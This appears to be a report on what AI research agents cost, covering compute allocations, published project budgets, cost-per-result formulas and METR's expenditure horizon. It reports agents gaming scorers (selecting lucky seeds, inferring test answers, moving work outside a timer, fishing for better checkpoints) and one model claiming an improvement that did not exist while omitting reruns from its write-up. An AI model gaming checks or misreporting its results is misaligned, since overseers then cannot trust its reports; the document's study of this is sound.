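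The largest UK awards prioritise fields other than AI safety. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI-driven scientific discovery as priorities for Open Access. A safety group could apply only by presenting its work as part of one of these. An earlier Innovator route offered 50,000 to 150,000 hours, but it closed in January 2026. UKRI expected Innovator applicants to have used a smaller award first, so a Gateway project may also help with later applications.

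*FAIR-Compute* (2026) describes allocation cycles of several months at two other UK facilities, IRIS-SCRC and DiRAC, with staff spending roughly 60 to 100 hours on a review. The Gateway route, meant for first-time users, is probably faster, but a group should check the current decision time before promising results to a funder.

Canada allocates most large compute awards through a yearly competition with a technical and a scientific review. The results from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) cover the scaling of GPU requests and the use of spare capacity by groups too small to compete. Researchers in the European Union can apply to EuroHPC, a joint program that runs supercomputers in several countries. The terms depend on the call and the machine.

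Most free computing time goes to institutions that already have resources. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of users of the national systems from 2014 to 2023 and used about three quarters of the computing time. NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027, and in September 2026 NSF gave $35 million to a new centre that is working out how NAIRR will run permanently. Today's limits at both US programs may therefore not last for the length of a multi-year budget.

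### Why allocations suit agents badly

Allocations usually don't cover closed models, so a lab with 10,000 free GPU-hours on Isambard-AI still needs money or API credits to run an agent on Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra.

NAIRR is the main exception, because companies donate to it. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed Anthropic and OpenAI among its model providers and Microsoft Azure among its cloud providers, while donations from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud services were paused. According to NSF's list of pledges from the pilot phase, OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Microsoft promised $20 million in Azure credits, which also give access to OpenAI's models, and Anthropic offered API access to ten researchers working on climate change. NAIRR's priorities include interpretability, security and trust, so a safety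 project would fit the program. But these sums cover many projects, and some of the credits may already be gone.

Queues are also a problem for agents, which work in short cycles and choose each experiment after seeing the last result. Most supercomputers run batch jobs, for which the user submits a script, states how many GPUs it needs and for how long, and waits for a turn. If each job waits more than an hour, the agent's prompt cache expires every time, even when it is stored for an hour.

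The cost depends on how the agent groups its experiments. In the 300-turn run on Fable 5.2, which cost $18, submitting the 150 experiments one at a time would add about $250 in lost caches. Submitting them in ten batches of fifteen would add about $18 and reduce the number of waits from 150 to ten. The agent would then have to plan each batch before seeing any of its results, which works well for comparing settings but less well for tracking down a bug.

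Interactive sessions avoid some waiting, but centres restrict their use. According to ACCESS, DeltaAI's interactive queue charges a higher rate and limits each user to eight node-hours of running jobs (a node is one machine with several GPUs). Ordinary jobs stop after 30 minutes unless the user requests more time. This would cut off any run in the small case that went even slightly over its half hour, so the agent's instructions should include the time limit and a requirement to save progress regularly.

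Requesting more than a job needs also wastes the allocation. *FAIR-Compute* notes that the usual accounting charges for the time a user reserves, whether or not the processors do any work. An agent that holds a GPU while it reads results and plans its next step therefore uses up the allocation as if it were training. It is better to run the agent on a cheap ordinary computer and request GPUs only for the experiments.

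That arrangement also helps with internet access. An agent has to contact the model company on every turn, and many clusters block internet access on the machines that run jobs. An agent on an outside computer can reach its model but needs a way to log in to the cluster. Centres often require a person to confirm each login on a phone, and may not allow a program to act unattended under someone's account, so a group should ask about both rules before applying. If the centre forbids unattended access, the agent can prepare a batch of jobs for a person to check and submit each evening.

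Software may also need changes. DeltaAI uses ARM processors, which can't run programs built for the x86 processors in most servers, and it runs containers (packaged software environments) with Apptainer rather than the more common Docker. An agent can do much of the conversion, but this uses tokens and GPU time.

Renting may be the better choice for the small case, even for a group that could get free compute time, because a researcher who spends two days adapting the agent to a cluster has probably used more than $411 in salary. The $30,100 bill for the larger case justifies much more preparation. A practical compromise is to let the agent develop and debug its experiments on one rented GPU, where it gets results immediately, and then submit the long runs to the allocation as a batch.

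## What published projects have paid

In 2024, Lu and colleagues reported that *The AI Scientist*, an early system that went from an idea to a finished manuscript without human help, could produce a paper for less than $15. Reported costs for projects from 2026 range from about $4 for one run to $18,000 for five days' work by nine agents. Much of this range comes from differences in what each project counted. Some count only tokens, others add GPUs, and few include the pilots, repeats and failed attempts that came before the published result.

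### A few dollars per run

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested agents on five problems from papers that leading AI conferences had highlighted in 2025. Agents received each paper's data, scoring scripts and baselines (the older methods it had improved on), but not its new method. An agent running on GPT-5 had 12 hours, one A100 GPU and $10 of model use to beat the best baseline. It made three attempts at each problem.

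Only one of the 15 runs succeeded, but it also beat the method in the original paper. Tokens for the main task cost an average of $4.31 per problem, ranging from $1.62 to $9.66, so the one success took about $65 in tokens across all 15 runs. Fifteen 12-hour runs on an A100 GPU would cost another $243 at Massed Compute's price of $1.35 per hour.

Garikaparthi and colleagues found that a larger budget did not help. They gave the best run on each problem another 12 hours and $10, but most runs had already stopped improving, and the agent used the extra time on retries. In a separate test, they told the agent the original paper's central idea, but it still failed to beat the baselines, mostly because it could not get the idea working in time.

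Some of the GPU time produced nothing. In one run with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a training job crashed and its log file stopped growing. Over roughly the next nine hours, the agent checked the file at least six times, guessed that the output was delayed, and kept waiting. Nine hours on an A100 costs about $12, almost three times the average token bill.

The project spent over $300 on model use and about $360 on GPU time. It included 15 main runs, five extensions, and at least 20 runs with hints or different agent programs. If all of these had used their full allowances, the project would have spent about $500 on models and $810 on the GPU, and a group planning something similar should probably budget for those amounts. A lab with an older GPU could avoid most of the hardware cost, because the problems need no more than 12 GB of graphics memory.

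Harder tasks cost more. In their survey of earlier benchmarks, Garikaparthi and colleagues list a budget of about $123 for RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, and $466 for PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published papers.

### Campaigns of fifty experiments

*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the bank Morgan Stanley that takes a dataset and a goal and runs a series of experiments, called a campaign. One agent explores the data, and others write and test the scoring code. A "strategist" agent then proposes experiments, and "worker" agents program them, run them on four H100 GPUs and analyse the results. Each campaign stopped after 50 experiments and took 12 to 48 hours.

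The system did well on problems with a clear score. Its traffic forecasts had errors 23% to 25% lower than a baseline that repeats last week's figures, and the GPU programs it wrote with GPT-5.2 ran 4.4 times as fast, on average, as a standard compiler's output. It also looked for the best way to train a small language model in 20 minutes, scored in bits per byte, where a lower number means the model predicts text better. With Claude Opus 4.6, it reached 0.758, and with GPT-5.2, it reached 0.970, compared with 1.248 for a training script that GPT-5.2 wrote in one attempt for under $1.

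A campaign cost about $120 in tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6, $150 to $190 with GPT-5.2 and $200 with Opus 4.6. Tokens for a typical campaign cost $3 to $4 per experiment, but later experiments cost more because the strategist had a longer record of results to read. The bank ran the experiments on its own GPUs. Hogan and colleagues estimate that renting GPUs would add $100 to $600 per campaign, which would bring the total to between about $220 and $800.

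The published token counts are more useful for budgeting than the dollar totals because anyone can apply current prices to them. The language-model campaign with Opus 4.6 used 116.9 million input tokens and 1.5 million output tokens over 2,512 requests. On Claude Fable 5.2, the same number of tokens would cost about $83 if nearly all the input came from the cache and $995 if none of it did. Fable would probably take a different number of steps, so these figures are only a starting point for a pilot.

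One campaign is weak evidence of what a system can do. Hogan and colleagues ran the experimental phase with GPT-5.2 five times from the same inputs, and the best scores ranged from 0.964 to 1.020. A much simpler program, which tried one change at a time and kept those that helped, scored 1.020 for about $50. Depending on luck, a group that ran each system once could have concluded that the extra $100 bought a clear improvement or nothing at all. The repeats cost $50 to $70 each because they reused the earlier phases.

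Choosing a cheap model can also waste the whole budget. GPT-5.1-mini ran 33 experiments for about $40 but never calculated the score correctly, so none of its results were usable.

All the runs together cost about $2,500 in tokens. The seven campaigns in the paper's cost breakdown account for roughly half of that. The rest was spent on the GPU programming campaigns, repeats, and tests with one part of the system removed at a time.

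### Nine agents on one problem for $18,000

Anthropic's figure of $22 per agent-hour comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The agents worked on how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, a small-scale version of a problem people may face when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion. The models' main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better.

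The score, called performance gap recovered, compares three levels of accuracy:

**score = (student trained with the new method − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)**

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. Each agent started with a different research direction and shared its findings and code with the others. Together they worked for 800 hours, and model use and compute cost about $18,000 in total.

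The 0.97 probably overstates what the agents achieved, because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to select lucky random seeds or work out the answers to individual test questions. Results on new data are more informative. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Anthropic then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

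The $18,000 appears to cover only the nine agents that produced the main result. Wen and colleagues also ran a second team of nine without assigned directions, and it improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. If that team worked for as long, it would have cost about another $18,000. Before running either team, they did many development runs, including tests of fixed workflows and of different ways to share findings. Staff also built three sets of test problems and repeatedly patched the scoring system as the agents found new ways to cheat. Anthropic has released the code and data, so another group could avoid some of this work.

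### Ten alignment failures at $4 an agent-hour

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a second Anthropic team, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gave agents the broader task of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one H200, and compared scores on a shared leaderboard.

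Each method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed, combined across three to five benchmarks. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), with 82% for deception. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

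These gains may have come with losses in other abilities. The study rejected any method that significantly reduced general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but its tests could only detect falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, and for five of them the fall was 9.5 to 12 points.

For a human baseline, 28 researchers averaging 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. According to Anthropic's summary, agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average, compared with 20% for the six human proposals.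 The best attempts were much closer, with Claude's best method scoring 20% higher than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues estimate that inference cost roughly $4 per agent-hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours use 240 agent-hours, so inference cost at most about $960 per failure.

GPU time adds to this cost. The agents tried 163 methods on deception, which is about 80 hours of training, or $295 at the H200 price of $3.62 an hour. Scoring also needed GPUs, and each benchmark could take up to about 30 minutes, so running deception's three benchmarks on every method could have taken another 245 hours and cost $885. Including training and scoring, the deception run could have cost about $2,100 in total.

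Even that leaves out several other models the study used. Four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents surveyed the literature before each run. Two monitors read the code and write-up of every method before training, and other models graded some of the benchmark answers. Another monitor searched the full record of each attempt for cheating and found it in 2.4% of them.

The study also included a 60-hour trial on a production-scale model, in which Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Fine-tuning a model of that size more than 50 times would cost far more than the half-hour runs on small models, and an outside group could not do it without access to the model's parameters.

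### Why $4 and $22 are not comparable

The April figure includes compute, unlike the August figure. If each August agent had used a dedicated H200 for the whole run, the August rate with compute would have been about $7.60, still a third of the April rate.

The experiments also differed in size. A training run in April could take up to two hours, four times as long as in August. The April study does not break down its $18,000 into tokens and compute, but if inference also cost $4 an hour, the remaining $18 an hour would rent six or seven H100s per agent at $2.74 each.

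The August agents' token costs were probably lower because they started a new session for every method and carried over only a file of notes on what they had tried, instead of re-reading days of history. They also spent much of their time waiting for training and scoring, when they used few or no tokens.

In the open-ended projects by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), agents using Claude Opus 4.8 spent under $1,500 on models for each question. If they worked for the full six days, inference cost less than about $10 an hour. This is consistent with the other rate for Opus 4.8, $4 an hour, but the tasks were very different.

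Using the wrong hourly rate can make a budget several times too high or too low. The 1,943 agent-hours in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues would cost about $7,800 at $4 an hour and about $42,700 at $22. Neither figure is a good estimate of what they paid, because their agents used models with different prices and most of their problems needed no GPU.

Cost per experiment is easier to compare. The deception run cost at most $5.90 in inference for each method the agents tried, not far from AlphaLab's $3 to $4 per experiment, despite different models and tasks. A group that knows roughly how many experiments it needs could budget a similar amount for each, add its own GPU costs, and check the estimate with a pilot.

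### From the final run to the whole project

Most of the computing in the August study was probably used for experiments other than the ten main runs. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea with 30 in which agents chose their own direction, and found that the human ideas made no difference. The researchers also set 12 agents to work for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and gave each of these agents eight H100s.

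The table below gives the estimated cost of these parts at the prices used above, assuming each of the 60 comparison runs had five agents, lasted 48 hours and tested 150 methods.

| Part of the study | Inference | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten main runs | up to $9,600 | $2,900 for training |
| 60 runs comparing starting ideas | up to $57,600 | up to $16,300 for training |
| Two week-long runs on larger models | $16,100 | $88,400 |
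| Total | up to $83,300 | up to $107,600 |

The inference figures are probably too high, because some runs stopped early. The GPU figures may be too low, because they leave out scoring. Anthropic also paid the human researchers $150 an hour, or $36,000 in total if every idea took the full eight hours. The whole study could therefore have cost over $200,000, more than twenty times the inference bill for the ten main runs.

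A university group would not need to repeat all of this. Anthropic has released the agent program and the benchmarks, and a group studying one failure on a small model could aim to spend close to the $2,100 estimated for deception. It would still need a few pilot runs and at least one repeat to check that the result was not luck, and three or four runs at that price would cost about $6,000 to $8,000. If the group then wanted to show that its method works on a 70-billion-parameter model, that step could easily cost more than all the earlier runs combined.

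Benchmarks become expensive because each question goes to several models under several conditions. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge research ideas. It asks them to forecast which papers will attract the most citations or win awards, what a professor will work on next, and how well models will score on other benchmarks. The models see only evidence from before a cutoff date, and later events supply the answers, so nobody has to pay experts to label the questions.

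The benchmark has more than 30,000 questions and cost $11,364 to develop, although it involves no model training. Ye and colleagues compared models that answered directly with agents that could search the evidence and run code, and limited the agents to 15, 30 or 50 messages. Higher limits generally improved accuracy, but how much the tools helped depended heavily on the task.

A team can keep such costs down by testing every condition on a few hundred questions first, then running the full set only for the comparisons that matter. Higher message limits need care because going from 15 messages to 50 can multiply the tokens an agent reads by much more than three.

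### The projects compared

The table gives the published costs, apart from the limit of $960 per failure, which follows from the hourly rate and the time allowed.

| Project | Scale | Result | Cost | What the cost leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garikaparthi and colleagues | 15 main runs of up to 12 hours, plus extensions and variants | 1 of the 15 beat the baseline | over $300 for models and about $360 for GPUs | staff time to prepare the problems |
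| Hogan and colleagues | up to 50 experiments per campaign | beat simple baselines in three areas | $120 to $200 per campaign, about $2,500 in all | GPUs, at $100 to $600 per campaign |
| Wen and colleagues | 9 agents, 800 agent-hours | 0.97, against 0.23 for two researchers; no significant gain on a production model | about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour | second team, development runs, staff time |
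| Chen and colleagues | 5 agents per failure for up to 48 hours | closed 26% to 96% of the safety gap | about $4 per agent-hour, or at most $960 per failure | GPUs, monitors, scoring, comparison runs, human ideas |
| Kirgis and colleagues | up to six days per question | experts rejected both papers | under $1,500 per question for models | GPUs, days of expert review |
| Ye and colleagues | over 30,000 forecasting questions | agents generally did better with higher message limits | $11,364 | tests of newer models |

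## When an agent costs less than a researcher

An hour of agent time at $4 or $22 is cheap compared with an hour of a researcher's time, but agents often fail, and someone has to check which runs failed. A group choosing between an agent and a researcher should therefore compare the cost per usable result.

### Cost per accepted result

Let C be the cost of a run, including any experiment compute, h the hours a person spends checking it, w that person's hourly cost, and p the share of runs that succeed. Then:

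**cost per accepted result = (C + h·w) / p**

A $200 run that takes three hours to check at $60 an hour costs $380. If one run in five succeeds, the group pays to run and check five on average, so an accepted result costs $1,900, about ten times the $200 bill for a single run.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), by Erol and colleagues, compares language models using the same formula but leaves out checking. It also includes a human expert, at the price of the expert's labour, and takes the cheapest option for each problem. It treats the expert as almost certain to succeed, which is reasonable for problems with known answers but generous for research, where people also spend much of their time on ideas that fail.

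The formula assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. Runs of the same task vary, but they share the model's weaknesses. A 20% success rate might mean that every task works one time in five, or that a fifth of the tasks always work and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed task only adds to the bill. If a task's true success rate were 20%, ten failures in a row would happen about 11% of the time, so a group that has spent $3,800 on ten failures should probably change the task or do it by hand. Even when runs are independent, a 90% chance of at least one success takes eleven runs, or $4,180.

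Trying the agent once and giving the task to a person if it fails is safer than rerunning the agent until it succeeds, because there is no limit on how many runs that could take. The group pays $380 for the attempt and, four times in five, the full cost of the human work as well. At $60 an hour, this is cheaper on average than starting with a person if the task would take that person more than about 32 hours. Repeated runs have the same break-even point.

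The formula also holds only if checking catches every failure. If the checker wrongly accepts one failed run in ten, five runs produce, on average, one good result and 0.4 bad ones. The cost per accepted result appears to fall to about $1,360, but 29% of the accepted results are wrong. Automatic tests can also accept bad work. In a March 2026 research note, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests for SWE-bench Verified problems. A group that relied on such tests alone would underestimate its cost per usable result by about half.

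### When checking costs more than the run

Some work costs little to produce but takes a long time to check. The table compares the $200 run with a $20 run that takes 24 hours to check, assuming a 20% success rate and a $60 hourly wage for both. The last column adds a half-hour initial check that rejects three-quarters of the failed runs and keeps every successful one.

| | Checking per run | Cost per accepted result | With a first look |
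|---|---|---|---|
| $200 run | 3 hours | $1,900 | $1,510 |
| $20 run | 24 hours | $7,300 | $3,130 |

For the $20 run, a free model would save $100 out of $7,300. A model that cost $200 a run but succeeded twice as often would cut the cost to $4,100. When checking costs more than the runs, it makes sense to pay for the model with the best success rate and to try to find bad runs early.

A group can also include the cost of fixing an agent's failed runs. METR's *Metrics of Agent Ability* (2026) describes how GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, adds the costs of expert review and human rework to the cost of generating an answer. A failed run that a researcher can fix in two hours is closer to a success than to a total loss, so counting it as worthless makes the agent look more expensive than it is.

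### What an hour costs at a university

METR values human work on AI research at $150 an hour, which corresponds to a $300,000 salary and 2,000 working hours a year. Academic researchers cost much less. The table applies the same 2,000 hours to three other kinds of staff and repeats the $200 example for each. The yearly costs are assumptions. They include benefits and, for the student, tuition, but not university overheads. Actual costs vary widely between institutions and countries.

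| Researcher | Yearly cost | Cost per hour | Cost per accepted result | Break-even task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | $70,000 | $35 | $1,525 | 44 hours |
| Postdoc | $90,000 | $45 | $1,675 | 37 hours |
| Nonprofit researcher | $120,000 | $60 | $1,900 | 32 hours |
| AI company researcher | $300,000 | $150 | $3,250 | 22 hours |

The last column shows how long the task would have to take a person before the agent became cheaper:

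**break-even hours = (C/w + h) / p**

Tokens and GPUs cost everyone about the same, but a doctoral student's time costs less than a company researcher's. In this example, the agent therefore has to replace twice as many hours of the student's work as of the researcher's to pay for itself. Even if tokens were free, it would have to replace 15 hours of work to break even, because each of the five runs takes three hours to check.

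For many groups, an agent saves time rather than money. The grant pays a student's full stipend even if an agent saves the student a week of work, and the agent's bill is an added expense. That expense is worthwhile only if the student does something useful with the week. The student may also need to learn how to do the work that the agent would take over.

### METR's expenditure horizon

Cost per accepted result suits tasks that either succeed or fail. Many research tasks instead have a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, so groups need to know how much improvement each dollar buys. METR proposed a measure for this case in *Expenditure Horizon*, published in July 2026. An agent's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent improves the score at least as much as a person would for the same money.

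The measure assumes that an agent makes quick gains and then slows down, while a person keeps finding improvements at a steady rate. METR explains this with its earlier *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, in which agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Running the agent a second time doesn't double the gain, because the first run already found the improvements the agent is able to find.

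METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contributors, who estimated that six of their improvements together took 142 hours and gave a 9.8% speedup. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each record, then raised its figures by 58% because they were lower than the contributors' estimates. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours per 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

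Six models then worked alone, starting from the contest's 78th record, set in March 2026. They included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. Each had constant access to 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and GPUs over five days.

The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their programs again. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. At the human rate, 1.5% is worth $3,750, far less than the cost of a $10,000 run. The contest's maintainer would also have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes were tricks that worked only for this contest's exact target.

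Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted GPU time. A cheaper set-up would save money but barely change the horizon, which was limited by what the agent could find. Even if Opus 4.8 had produced its 1.5% for free, the horizon could not have been higher than $3,750, because a person could have matched that result for that amount.

A group saves the most by switching from the agent to a person before the break-even point, when another dollar spent on the agent starts to bring less improvement than a dollar spent on a person would. If it keeps spending on the agent until the break-even point, it gets what the same money would have bought from a person and saves nothing.

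### How firm the $3,300 is

The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work, as METR's own test of this assumption shows:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 horizon | GPT-5.5 horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 limit for a run, so it appears to rest on extrapolation.

The true human cost may be higher than $2,500, because METR did not count the roughly 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for direct work on a record. Doubling the human cost to $5,000 would raise Opus 4.8's horizon to about $7,000.

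University wages, however, make agents less competitive with researchers. At $45 an hour, sixteen hours of a postdoc's time cost $720. METR left out the contributors' GPU costs, but these were only $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records, and including them would keep the total below $1,000 per 1%. At that price, the same agents are worth using for only about the first hundred dollars of spending. This assumes that an ordinary postdoc could work as fast as the contest's best contributors, which is doubtful, but it is a reason not to apply a company's break-even point to a university.

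The NanoGPT code was also unusually hard to improve, because dozens of people had already worked on it. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that worked on Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, another small training project. In two days, the agent tried about 700 changes, kept about 20, and cut training time by about 11%. Most academic code is probably closer to nanochat. But people also make quick progress on code like this. In the early speedrun, when contributors could borrow known techniques, a 1% speedup cost about $200 in labour.

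### Newer models, and people working with agents

METR's July figures are probably out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. That month, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun.

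The research group Fulcrum found a similar jump in a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one A100 as fast as possible. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fulcrum gave three models five runs each, with 100 million tokens per run. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record of 1.98 seconds. Fable 5 cut it by 7.6% by training on smaller images first, a known technique that nobody had used in this contest. Four of Fable's five runs found some form of it.

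Checking the results was a large part of the work. By the end of the runs, the automatic timer showed a 22% gain for Fable, but much of that came from tricks such as moving work outside the timed period, searching for faster machines, and letting the GPU cool before each trial. Fulcrum's staff had to go through the solutions to separate the tricks from the real improvements. A group that relied on the timer alone would have thought the gain was nearly three times its real size.

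All of these tests leave out the usual arrangement, in which a researcher works with an agent. METR expects a person who uses an agent well to do better than either alone, but notes that in some earlier research people did worse with AI than without it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a first attempt to measure what people and agents achieve together. METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The 3.6 hours saved are worth $540 at $150 an hour and $162 at $45, so a university paying the lower rate should be willing to spend up to $162 more on tokens for the newer model on a task like this. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI,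 so it doesn't measure the full value of having an agent.

### Do costs rise as tasks get longer?

A group writing a three-year budget also needs to know whether agents will stay cheap as they take on longer tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that they may not. A reply on the discussion forum LessWrong used METR's data to reach the opposite conclusion.

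Both start from METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Ord used a METR chart of how this horizon grows with the spending limit per task. He divided the limit by the horizon to get an hourly cost and compared it with a human rate of $120 an hour.

At their most efficient, the models cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. Hourly costs rose steeply near each model's maximum horizon. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord called moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He warned that the chart covered few models and that the OpenAI prices were estimates based on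 o1, an older, expensive model.

For each model, the LessWrong reply compared the token cost of successful runs on tasks near the model's 50% horizon with the cost of a person doing the same tasks. For current models, the token cost was typically about 3% of the human cost, and this ratio had not risen from one generation to the next. Capping spending at 1/4 or even 1/32 of human cost hardly slowed the growth in horizons, which still doubled about every three months.

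Most of the disagreement comes from the difference between a spending limit and actual spending. Suppose a model solves most two-hour tasks for $2 each. It also solves a few eight-hour tasks, but only with a limit of $20. These successes raise the horizon that METR fits to all the tasks, so the model reaches a two-hour horizon only with the $20 limit. Ord's method divides that $20 by two hours and gives $10 an hour, while the reply's method divides the $2 actually spent and gives $1. Something like this happened with GPT-5, which typically spent $1.29 on the one- to two-hour tasks it solved but needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of that length.

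When the reply applied Ord's method to its own price data, the hourly costs were 9 to 64 times higher than actual spending. Ord's published figure of $120 an hour for a two-hour task implies a $240 limit, almost 190 times what GPT-5 typically spent. The o1 prices probably explain part of the additional gap.

The 3% figure leaves out failed runs. At a 50% success rate, each success comes with one failure. If failures cost the same as successes, the ratio doubles to 6%, and if they cost three times as much, it rises to 12%. The ratio also depends on the researcher's wage. A cost equal to 3% of an engineer's wage at $120 an hour is 8% of a postdoc's at $45. Even with these adjustments, token costs are not close to human costs.

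Checking an agent's work can cost much more than running it. A two-hour task costs $240 at Ord's human rate, and an agent run at 3% of that costs $7.20. If a person at the same rate spends half an hour checking each run, two runs cost $134, or 56% of the human cost, and almost 90% of that $134 is checking. For budgeting, the reply is the better guide to the token cost of a typical successful task, but that cost may be a minor part of the decision. Ord's analysis is more useful as a warning against raising the spending limit to get the last few successes.

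A result from the programming benchmark MirrorCode suggests that long tasks can be cheap. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 completed one task in 14 hours for $251. METR and the research group Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, estimated that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is $3,600 to $30,600 of a postdoc's time, so the agent cost 1% to 7% as much.

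### Open-ended research

Contests and programming tasks have a target that a computer can check. Two studies from 2026 suggest that agents are much worse value for money when the task is to come up with a new idea and show that it works.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had not seen the method's paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $8,200 at the H100 price used earlier.

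GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after correcting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement, although the model reported one. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. In its working notes, Fable 5 described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Epoch's researchers had to check every claim by hand.

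The difficulty lay partly in carrying out the paper's idea. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training, but neither matched the original result. Astra scored highest, by partly rebuilding the human method. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short in a separate test in which Epoch gave it the paper's text.

The test covers only one successful discovery. Most researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would not have matched it either, and Epoch did not compare the cost of the agents with the cost of the human project. The test is good evidence that a few thousand dollars spent on agents will not reliably buy a result of this quality, but it does not show how often a person would produce one for the same money.

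In the other study, by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Even an agent that succeeded three times in four would fail twice in a row about 6% of the time, so the run records are more informative than the scores.

Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors first tried. They rejected the most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When later reviews criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to their papers but did not change the design.

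The agents' own reviews could have saved some of the experts' time. Each agent could send its draft to a second agent that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same problems as the human experts. A group could use this kind of review for the half-hour first look described above, and ask an expert to read only the papers that pass. Kirgis and colleagues caution that they had no good papers to test the reviewer on, so it might reject everything. One of the outside AI review tools was too lenient and recommended accepting early drafts.

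Newer models may do better, but there is little evidence yet that they can work unsupervised. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

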